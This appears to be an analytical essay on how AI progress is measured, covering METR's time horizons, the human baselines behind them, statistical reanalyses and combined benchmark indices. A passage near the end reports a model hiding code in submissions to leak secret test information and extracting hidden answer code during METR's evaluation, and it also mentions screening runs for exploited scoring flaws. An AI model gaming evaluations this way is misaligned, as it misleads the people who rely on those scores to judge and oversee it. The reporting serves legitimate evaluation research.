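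Sampling comes first because it determines which people the result describes. *H-ARC* contrasts its randomly assigned online participants with selective groups such as AI researchers, who might include the inventor of the puzzles. Sample size also matters, because two testers are enough to show that a set of puzzles is solvable but far too few to estimate an average score.

Pay affects which tasks people attempt as well as how hard they try. Chollet and colleagues paid participants $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. A participant might reasonably skip a hard puzzle to look for an easier one. Since viewing a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, skipping would usually have lowered the human average. Most participants apparently worked through the puzzles in order, as instructed, so the effect may have been small.

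People and models should also have the same tools and comparable time. In METR's suite, people attempting the seven long research-engineering tasks could use AI tools. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the human scores, which set the pass mark for the models. On most of the other tasks, they threw out attempts by people who had used disallowed AI tools.

Finally, a single line doesn't show how much human performance varies. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 sessions differed considerably in both speed and accuracy. If the chart omits this spread, a reader who sees a model five points below the line can't tell whether it scored below nearly everyone tested or above a third of them.

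### How METR timed its testers

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically has about four human attempts at each of the 228 tasks in its current suite. To estimate how long a task takes a human, METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two times is the square root of their product. For 29% of the tasks, it has no valid measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

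The human times also come from different people depending on the length of the task. In the original study, METR employees did the shortest tasks, which take under a minute, and outside contractors did the longer ones. When METR (2026) released the current suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The times for the other 26 are estimates, and tasks this long matter most for placing the strongest models.

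Discarding failures makes a large difference because only 286 of the original study's 558 attempts at tasks longer than a minute succeeded. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after six. The recorded length is about 2 hours and 27 minutes, and the six-hour failure has no effect on it.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out failed human attempts. Working out how people's chance of success depends on the time they spend would have taken many more attempts. They also wanted to exclude failures that had little bearing on a model's difficulties, such as when someone got bored or lacked the right expertise. Their payment scheme added to these failures by rewarding people for guessing quickly, or for giving up and moving on to a task where they expected to earn more.

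METR concedes that leaving out failed human attempts makes the recorded times too short, particularly for long tasks, many of which people failed more than half the time. Its later comparison of different domains adjusted task lengths for human failures where it had the data, according to METR's account of the method.

When Kwa and colleagues apply their method to people, these failures bring the testers' time horizon down to about 1.5 hours, less than o3's 110 minutes. One might expect eight hours, since METR paid the testers for up to that long per task. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low, for the reasons above.

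A LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, shows how sensitive this comparison is to the human baseline. It defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model's success rate crosses that of METR's testers. For Claude Opus 4.5, the result is 444 billion minutes, or over 800,000 years, but it would fall to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The estimated date at which models reach human level would move much less, from early to late 2026.

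### Witkin's objection, and which way the errors point

Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and, separately, thinks the human times are so flawed that they compromise the whole chart. On the human times, he cites the paper that introduced HCAST, the suite that supplies most of METR's tasks longer than a minute. METR recruited the 140 HCAST testers "primarily" through its employees' professional network, and they made about four attempts each. He estimates that the time horizon study had around three successful times per task. He considers it unscientific to generalise from three people in one social network to all software engineers, let alone all humans.

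Witkin's other complaint is that METR paid testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so a slow tester earned more in wages. In replies to readers at Transformer, which published the essay, he says the chart should not change anyone's views at all because it is too noisy to show anything beyond the fact that AI is getting better at software engineering.

METR has addressed much of this without naming him. In a January note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026), one of the study's main authors accepts that the measurements are imprecise and that choices about human times could shift a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25, but maintains that the long-run growth rate is sound.

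Witkin is right that three people per task is very few. According to the note, an ordinary average of the times would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean. If times are roughly log-normal, as Kwa and colleagues say, this gap suggests that one tester is typically off by a factor of about two, and the mean of three testers by a factor of about 1.5. That is a large error for a single task, but independent errors mostly cancel out over many tasks. When Kwa and colleagues added random noise of this kind to the human times, their forecast barely changed.

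Bias that affects every task does not cancel out. If METR records human times that are too long, the models' horizons come out too long as well.

| Feature of the baseline | Effect on recorded human times | Effect on AI time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Testers more skilled than the average engineer | Too short for average engineers | Understated |
| Testers less skilled than top engineers | Too long for top engineers | Overstated |
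| Testers unfamiliar with the project | Too long for people who know it | Overstated |
| Hourly wages, if testers dawdled | Too long | Overstated |
| Failed attempts discarded | Too short, especially on long tasks | Understated |
| Geometric mean instead of ordinary average | Shorter by about a fifth | Lower |
| Experts' estimates for long tasks | Unknown | Unknown |

Recruitment through METR's network probably works against Witkin's conclusion. Most testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and Kwa and colleagues believe they were much more skilled than the average software engineer. If so, a broader sample would have been slower, and the models would have looked better by comparison.

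The argument that hourly pay encouraged testers to work slowly is weaker than it first appears. By Witkin's own account, a successful tester got a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest got another bonus at the full rate. On a task that takes two hours on average, at $100 an hour, a successful tester gets a $100 bonus and the fastest gets another $200. Dawdling for an extra hour earns $100, which could still be worthwhile for someone with no hope of being fastest and no other task to move on to. A reader at Transformer suggested testing whether people with different incentives would be faster, which seems the best way to settle the question.

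Familiarity with the project probably has the largest effect. Marcus and Ernest Davis point out in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the time a task takes depends on people's knowledge, experience and tools. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real issues from the team's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers who had already fixed them. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

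The models did roughly as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need only minutes. At one doubling every seven months, the factor of 5 to 18 between the contractors' and maintainers' times equals 16 to 29 months of progress. That range is rough because the comparison covers only a handful of issues, but "two hours of human work" clearly means little without specifying who does the work.

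Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the level. In METR's model, the probability of success depends on the ratio between a system's time horizon and the length of the task. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the line moves up without becoming steeper. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving the horizons would delay their forecast of a one-month horizon by only about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

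An error that grows with task length changes the slope, but not by much if it grows gradually. Suppose the recorded times are right for the shortest tasks but gradually fall to half the true length for tasks 10,000 times longer. METR would then record 12.3 doublings instead of 13.3, and a measured doubling time of 207 days would mean a true one of about 191.

An error confined to the longest tasks is more worrying. According to the January note, METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of these tasks have no measured times. If the estimates were all twice the true times, the newest models would be credited with a doubling that never happened. Witkin's objection therefore weakens precise claims about recent models and recent acceleration, but it doesn't justify ignoring a trend that runs from tasks taking seconds to tasks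 taking hours.

### The same score with different mistakes

A model can match people's scores without making the same mistakes. If a person and a model each solve half the tasks on a test, a chart shows the same score for both, no matter which tasks each one solved. They might solve the same half, or the model might solve exactly the tasks the person fails. If their successes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on about half the tasks.

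In METR's experiment with its own software, contractors often didn't know the tools or had forgotten a statistical technique. The models knew these things but had trouble with the wider context of the code. The simplest issue for the maintainers, adding comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes. A contractor took an hour and a half to produce an acceptable version, and the models failed in all of about 30 attempts.

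In another experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents and tried to make it messier by giving the files meaningless names and not telling the test-taker which report to look in. This made the task harder for people, whose time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document called itself the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. This is only one task, and o1 is now an old model.

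Kwa and colleagues found that, even after allowing for how long each task takes people, models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.38, so something other than the time people need makes tasks hard for models in general.

The choice of tasks can hide part of the difference between people and models. METR made sure that a person had completed every task in its suite, and ARC-AGI-2 leaves out puzzles that people couldn't solve. Tests filtered this way can reveal tasks that people can do and models can't, but they can't reveal tasks that models can do and people can't.

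A person and a model that make different mistakes can solve more tasks together than either can alone. If each solves half the tasks and their successes are independent, together they would solve three-quarters, provided someone could tell which answers were right. But different mistakes also make it harder to replace one with the other. An office used to checking a new employee's work for forgotten statistics may not think to check whether a model put the comments into all ten files.

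## Human working time as a measure of task difficulty

Even perfectly measured human times would not establish premise 3 of the extrapolation argument, that equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal gains. METR's vertical axis is logarithmic, so the premise holds only if tasks get harder for AI by the same amount each time the human time doubles.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

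Once METR has a human time for every task, it gives each task to the AI system six times and records every run as a success or a failure. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs where the system may have exploited a flaw in the scoring, and human reviewers decide how to count them.

METR then fits the success curve, which relates the system's chance of success to human time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the method is logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. If *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time in minutes, the curve has the form

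ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*).

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. A system that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and one that succeeds half the time has even odds. *a* is the logarithm of the odds on a one-minute task. Each time the time a human needs doubles, the odds are divided by e^*b*, so a larger *b* means the odds fall faster as tasks get longer.

At even odds the left side is zero, so log₂(*t*) = *a*/*b*, and the 50% time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). For any other success rate *q*, the horizon is

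2^((*a* − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))) / *b*).

Many of METR's tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives tasks from large families less weight when it fits the curve. The calculation doesn't use the models' release dates. Nguyen and Fithian, who don't dispute the exponential growth on METR's chart, stress this point because it means that METR found the growth in the data and did not build it into the method.

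When METR uses human working time to measure difficulty, it counts only work that can't easily be split up, since anyone can make a job longer by adding more of the same. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

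METR added Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to its chart in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizons on METR's older set of tasks as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Both figures come from the same fitted curve, so the two are enough to reconstruct it.

Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.42 doublings. Over that distance the odds fall from 4 to 1, and the logarithm of the odds falls from 1.386 to 0. So *b* is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41, and *a* is about 3.3. Each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by a third. The same curve then gives a horizon for any success rate:

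| Success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | Reported |
| 80% | 27 minutes | Reported |
| 90% | about 7 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 95% | about 2 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

The last rows depend heavily on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape on very short tasks. METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, so the table is more useful as an example of the method than as a description of the model.

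### The dispute over the 50% threshold

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, some commentators worried that the model had "broken" it by solving nearly all of METR's tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at an arbitrary 50% success rate. He considers reliability the main problem with generative AI, and a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it. At 80%, METR's tasks would still leave plenty of room to measure improvement, and at 95% even more.

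He is right that the 80% horizon still has headroom. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, as in the original study, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of roughly 3 to 4 hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. But the 80% horizon would reach the same ceiling after another two or three doublings.

His point about reliability is also correct, but limited. On the fitted curve, the task length at which Opus 4.5 succeeds 95% of the time is about two minutes, so "4 hours and 49 minutes" is not the length of task that someone can give it and leave unchecked.

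Retrying helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, because failures are concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so no number of retries would take it past two-thirds. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a user who could recognise a good result would get at least one good result in six attempts about 98% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that failures were also concentrated by task across the whole dataset. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the system either always succeeded at the task or always failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

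This limits how much reliability a user can gain by retrying. But it also means that a 50% success rate can include many tasks that the model does very reliably, and a user might learn which ones they are. A commenter on Marcus's essay says that the usefulness of a system with 50% success depends on whether the user checks its output. A developer who checks everything before using it can keep the good results and discard the rest, but a company that sends the output straight to customers can't use the system at all.

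People do worse in the comparison than Marcus's argument suggests. About half of the testers' attempts at tasks longer than a minute failed, though not always for lack of ability, so their horizons would also be very short at a 95% success threshold. It would be unfair to compare a model's 95% horizon with the time a task takes only those people who finish it.

METR has practical reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. Mistakes in the tasks would also matter much more. If a model should succeed at 99 out of 100 short tasks, but one of those 99 is broken and can't be passed, the model's apparent failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%.

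Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured the trend at those rates. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. This could mean that the model had improved mostly on long tasks. It could also be noise, since METR thought the 50% estimate's upper limit of more than 20 hours was probably noise.

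If the trends for different success rates run parallel, requiring a higher rate delays a forecast by a fixed amount. With the original study's factor of four to six between the 50% and 80% horizons, the 95% horizon is 19 to 45 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 4 to 5.5 doublings behind it. At seven months per doubling, the delay is about two and a half to three years, or more than four years with the flatter curve of Opus 4.5.

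Data from real work show how much the time horizon depends on the success rate chosen as the threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If each range is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a curve of METR's form through the two October figures has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Naam's estimate from the same data works out at about 12 minutes for 80% success.

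The two-hour figure and the 15-minute figure are both fair descriptions of these agents. A manager deciding what to delegate without checking the work needs the 15-minute figure, and probably a stricter one.

### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps

METR's formula assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces that join smoothly, and constrained it so that a longer task could never count as easier on average. METR had tried splines without improving on the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate spline to each system, whereas they fitted a single one to all of them.

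The first version of the model changes only the line. The second also uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty together, based on who solved which items. In this version, each task has its own difficulty, which may be higher or lower than its human time would predict. The model also allows for related tasks being unusually hard or easy together, and for repeated runs on the same task tending to agree.

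A more flexible curve will always fit the data it was made from at least as well as a straight line, so a fair comparison tests how well each predicts other data. Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families and the families into five groups, then predicted the results for each group using a curve fitted to the other four. They kept families together so that a curve couldn't predict well just because it had been fitted to near-copies of the same tasks. Both of their versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used.

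Most of the improvement was in systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many from the time of GPT-4. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original confidence intervals, but for most individual systems the evidence is too weak to show any improvement. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are almost the same.

The new curve is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 3-minute one. A small gain in ability can therefore extend a system's horizon across this whole range, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

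On METR's chart, a system with a 15-minute horizon is almost two doublings ahead of one with a 4-minute horizon, or more than a year of progress at seven months per doubling. On Nguyen and Fithian's curve, the two systems have fairly similar chances of success on tasks of any length from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The scale of METR's chart made that rise in the GPT-4 period look like a larger improvement than it was.

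Premise 3 fails between 2 and 30 minutes and holds approximately over the rest of METR's current range, where the longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Anyone forecasting performance on month-long tasks has to assume that the relationship stays regular well beyond that, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect this. Among longer tasks, there might be another range where difficulty barely rises with human working time, which systems would cross quickly, or one where it rises steeply, which would hold them up for years.

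### Ability without the minutes

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. They call these estimates Rasch abilities, after the Rasch model, a simple model in item response theory in which the odds of success depend only on the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty. A given increase in ability multiplies the odds on every task by the same factor. An improvement that doubles the odds raises a 50% chance of success to 67% and a 10% chance to 18%.

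If the model is right, this scale has the equal steps that premise 3 requires. Like the Celsius scale, though, it has no true zero.

Nguyen and Fithian shifted and stretched the abilities to fit METR's axis, and the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. The rescaled abilities were visibly closer to METR's series than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own curve were. METR's method may therefore have been measuring ability and expressing it in minutes. If so, Nguyen and Fithian think the measurements could still be valuable, but that it would be wrong to call them time horizons.

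There are two reasons to be cautious about this match. The abilities come from the second version of the model, which uses human time to help estimate how difficult each task is, so they are not an independent check on whether human time was a good choice. Nguyen and Fithian also chose the shift and the stretch to bring the two series as close together as possible. They also tried a procedure that first estimates abilities and difficulties from the systems' successes and failures, and only then relates the difficulties to human time. Its predictions were nearly as good as those of their two main versions, which suggests that the quality of the predictions doesn't depend entirely on human time.

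This is partly reassuring for a forecaster. The steady upward line does not depend on every minute on the axis being equally meaningful, because the line looks much the same when drawn in units of ability. But a forecast in those units would be far less useful. A reader told that a later system will be a certain number of units better would still not know what that system could do.

### Five questions about a yardstick

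Human time isn't the only external yardstick someone could use. Nguyen and Fithian cite an older example from education, the Lexile Framework, which ties reading ability to something outside the test in a similar way. For any scale of this kind, they propose five questions:

1. Do the tasks represent real ones, so that a system that solves them is capable in the intended sense?
2. Is one number for each system's ability and one for each task's difficulty enough to predict success, or would a more complicated model do much better?
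3. Does the yardstick have an objective meaning, is that meaning relevant and the same for every task, and has anyone measured it well?
4. Does the yardstick predict how difficult tasks are for AI?
5. Does the relationship between the yardstick and difficulty stay the same along the scale, so that equal differences between systems mean the same thing everywhere?

They assume the answer to the first three questions is yes and test only the last two. On METR's software tasks, the time a human needs predicts difficulty well overall but poorly for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. Because of that range, multiplying human time by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount.

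Many of the other criticisms apply to the assumed answers. Witkin's complaints about the testers and the gap between contractors and maintainers both come under the third question. Kwa and colleagues found that models do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. One difficulty number per task can account for this, as long as the number doesn't have to come from human time alone. It would be a bigger problem if some systems were better at one kind of task and other systems at another, because then no single ranking of the systems by ability would be right.

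### Where human time is a poor guide

In 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied the method to other kinds of task for METR's comparison of domains. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Kwa and Cheng found little correlation between how long humans took to answer questions about videos and how often AI succeeded on them, and concluded that the time horizon was not a sound metric for such questions.

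A person answering a question about a two-hour film must first watch the film, whether the question is about a subtle motive or the colour of a car. Much of the human time then measures the length of the recording rather than the difficulty of the question. Software tasks involve less fixed time of this kind, though slow typing or searching through documentation might have a similar effect.

Marcus notes that Mythos's 16-hour horizon doesn't show that it can, for example, watch a two-hour Hollywood movie that nobody has seen before and sensibly discuss the plot. Kwa and Cheng's result suggests that even if a model could do this, calling it a "two-hour task" would tell us little about which other two-hour tasks the model could do.

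A later MIT study also found that human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of tasks from the labour market, so video is not an isolated exception. Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks might still fall on a useful scale from easy to hard for AI, with some feature other than human time explaining the order. They suggest, for instance, that human time may not be the best measure for robotics.

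OpenAI's figures show that human working time is a useful but limited measure of task difficulty. In October, agents' odds of success were a little over a third lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones, which is close to the drop per doubling on Opus 4.5's curve. But success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

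At the October rate of decline, task lengths would have to differ roughly 40-fold to produce a gap as large as the one between 79% and 25%. Length may explain some of the gap if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter. OpenAI also estimated the human times rather than timing testers. Still, knowing what a particular task at OpenAI involves would probably help more in predicting whether an agent would complete it than knowing that it takes a person three hours.

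### The chart runs out of hard tasks

Kwa conceded in the January note that METR's metric is imprecise, and METR warns on its web page that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. One reason it gives is that most jobs involve dealing with other people and aiming at results that no program can score. Models performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. A task that takes a human an hour can therefore be harder for a model under one scoring method than under another.

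Measurement has also become harder at the top of the range. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. The current suite, released in January 2026, helped by increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to METR. Claude Opus 4.6 was released the next month and solved some of the hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, double that of a rival released two months earlier, but with a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66, a range of almost four doublings. Lee quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

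With an interval that wide, nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or METR had simply lost the upper end of its scale.

Cheating is another source of uncertainty. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted these attempts. Because there are only a few dozen tasks as long as nine hours, a single wrong decision about one of them can change the estimate a great deal.

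METR has since relied partly on individual tasks that it can study more closely. METR (2026) used five such tasks in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, including a version of a competition to speed up the training of a language model and one that involved rating conceptual arguments.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues continues in this direction. Its title describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Some of its new tasks call for judgment. In two examples from Newsroom America's second-hand account, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

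By the same account, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings show improvement, but they aren't on a scale with equal steps. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

Human working time may be an especially poor measure of difficulty for tasks that depend on judgment. A person with good judgment might choose a promising research direction in ten minutes, while someone else spends a month and chooses badly. More time wouldn't necessarily help the second person, and recording the task as ten minutes long would make it look trivial.

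METR has also experimented with money as a measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. This metric needs no pass mark, because it measures how much improvement each dollar buys. It also counts the cost of computing, which METR's time horizons ignore.

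METR measured AI models' expenditure horizons on a competition in which volunteers had already cut the time needed to train a model from about 45 minutes to under two. It estimated that each further 1% cut in training time took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

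The human working time is again the weak part of this comparison. METR estimated it from interviews with two contributors and from an AI model's guesses about the effort behind each improvement, and describes the result as very uncertain. The contributors said most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. The estimate includes those hours, whereas the human times behind METR's time horizons leave out every failed attempt.

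## Combining many test scores into one number

Single benchmarks saturate, and even METR's much broader suite has run short of hard tasks. Researchers therefore combine results from many tests to track AI systems over many years. According to premise 4 of the extrapolation argument, these results add up to one general quantity. One number can summarise past test results well even if no single ability underlies them, but a forecast about untested work depends on such an ability existing.

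### Linking benchmarks through shared models

No single test works for both weak and strong models. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older set of common-sense language puzzles.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from different tests by linking the tests through models that have scores on several of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded the work. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

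They estimate one number for each model, its capability *C*, and two for each benchmark, its difficulty *D* and its slope *α*. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard. A program then searches for the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

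Suppose model X scores 80% on an easy benchmark and model Y scores 40% on a hard one. A third model, Z, links the benchmarks because it was tested on both, scoring 90% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and both slopes are 1, Z's capability is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2. The hard benchmark's difficulty is also 2.2, because Z scores 50% on it. X's capability is then 1.4 and Y's is 1.8. Y is the stronger model even though its score is half as high, and it should score about 86% on the easy benchmark.

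Ho and colleagues' method is close to the item response theory that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, but it treats a whole benchmark as one item, using the average score, because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and models were the same. Another is that very new benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

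The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also changes no prediction. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch's public index uses a different zero and unit, which puts GPT-5 at about 150.

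### What the index predicts

Ho and colleagues checked their scale against METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of the models in METR's data, then tested the line on the rest. The R² was 0.85, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. GPQA Diamond, a widely used subset of GPQA, gave 0.75 on its own, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average, which is surprising because it is a programming benchmark and METR's tasks are mostly about software.

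Six benchmarks had a higher R² than the index, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, about half as many as the index did. FrontierMath reached 0.97 with around ten models. With so few points, a very high R² is easy to get by luck.

The fitted line converts capability into a horizon of e^(3.69*C* − 4.58) minutes. For o3, with a capability of 2.51, this gives 108 minutes, close to METR's 110. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, compared with METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes. Adding 0.1 to capability raises the horizon by about 45%, so small errors in capability cause large errors in the horizon. The ten best models in the study were within roughly 0.2 of one another, which corresponds to a factor of two in time horizon.

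An R² of 0.85 is good evidence that the index carries more information than a typical benchmark. But it is weaker evidence of a general ability than it looks, because newer models tend to have both higher index values and longer horizons, and two quantities that rise over time will correlate even if they have little else in common.

One number also misses consistent differences between developers. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite Burnham, who analyzed nearly the same data and found one dimension that roughly matched their index and another he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

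### Why scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence, *g*, to explain it. Researchers measure the strength of this pattern with a principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people it typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation.

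Krakauer ran the same analysis on 19 language models and five benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. One component accounted for 90% of the variation. Larger samples give lower figures, though still higher than those for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports 66% for 591 models.

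Correlated test scores do not establish that language models have more general intelligence than people. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical *g*, which summarises correlations, from a causal *g*, which would explain them. Psychologists still disagree about whether people have a causal *g*. Scores might also correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of small skills, or because skills help one another develop.

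AI developers may simply be improving every skill at once, as Burnham suggests. Suppose five skills are unrelated, but each new generation of models is better at all of them. If release date accounts for 60% of the variation in each score, any two scores have a correlation of 0.6, and the main component captures (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5, or 68%, of the variation. That is more than psychologists usually find in people, even though the models in this example have no general ability.

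In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation on each benchmark. When he removed this trend, the main component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. The trend explains part of the pattern but not most of it, since models that were unusually good at one test for their release date were usually good at the others too.

Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size, which can differ enormously even between models released in the same month. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. A standard factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the factors explained. Model size predicted scores on this factor with an R² of 0.47. When Kearns included size in the factor model and allowed for the S-shaped relationship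 between capability and score, he found three smaller factors instead of a dominant one, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%.

Kearns's results don't fully support his conclusion that the single factor was illusory. Allowing for the S-shape was enough to split the factor into three, of 41%, 37% and 14%, even with size left out. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. For each of the 19 tasks, when that task was held out, his capability estimates predicted its results better than size alone did, so a model's other scores provide information beyond its size. Size and general ability can also both be part of the explanation. If making a model larger improves whatever it uses to solve problems of every kind, a general factor would correlate with size because size helps to cause it.

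The tests may also be too similar. Ilić and Gignac suspect that this inflated their 66%, and they declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" because that would require spatial as well as verbal tests. They also suggest that the models' scores may reflect achievement, meaning what a model has learned, more than intelligence. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds overlap between tests on a leaderboard of language models. The scores share a single general factor, but GSM8K and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, are correlated beyond what that factor explains because some MMLU questions are about mathematics and science.

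A different set of tests can produce a different number of factors. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three: reasoning, comprehension, and language modelling, the basic skill of predicting text. They had data on only 29 models, and their factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science. The three factors also correlated with one another, so a weaker general factor could still lie behind them.

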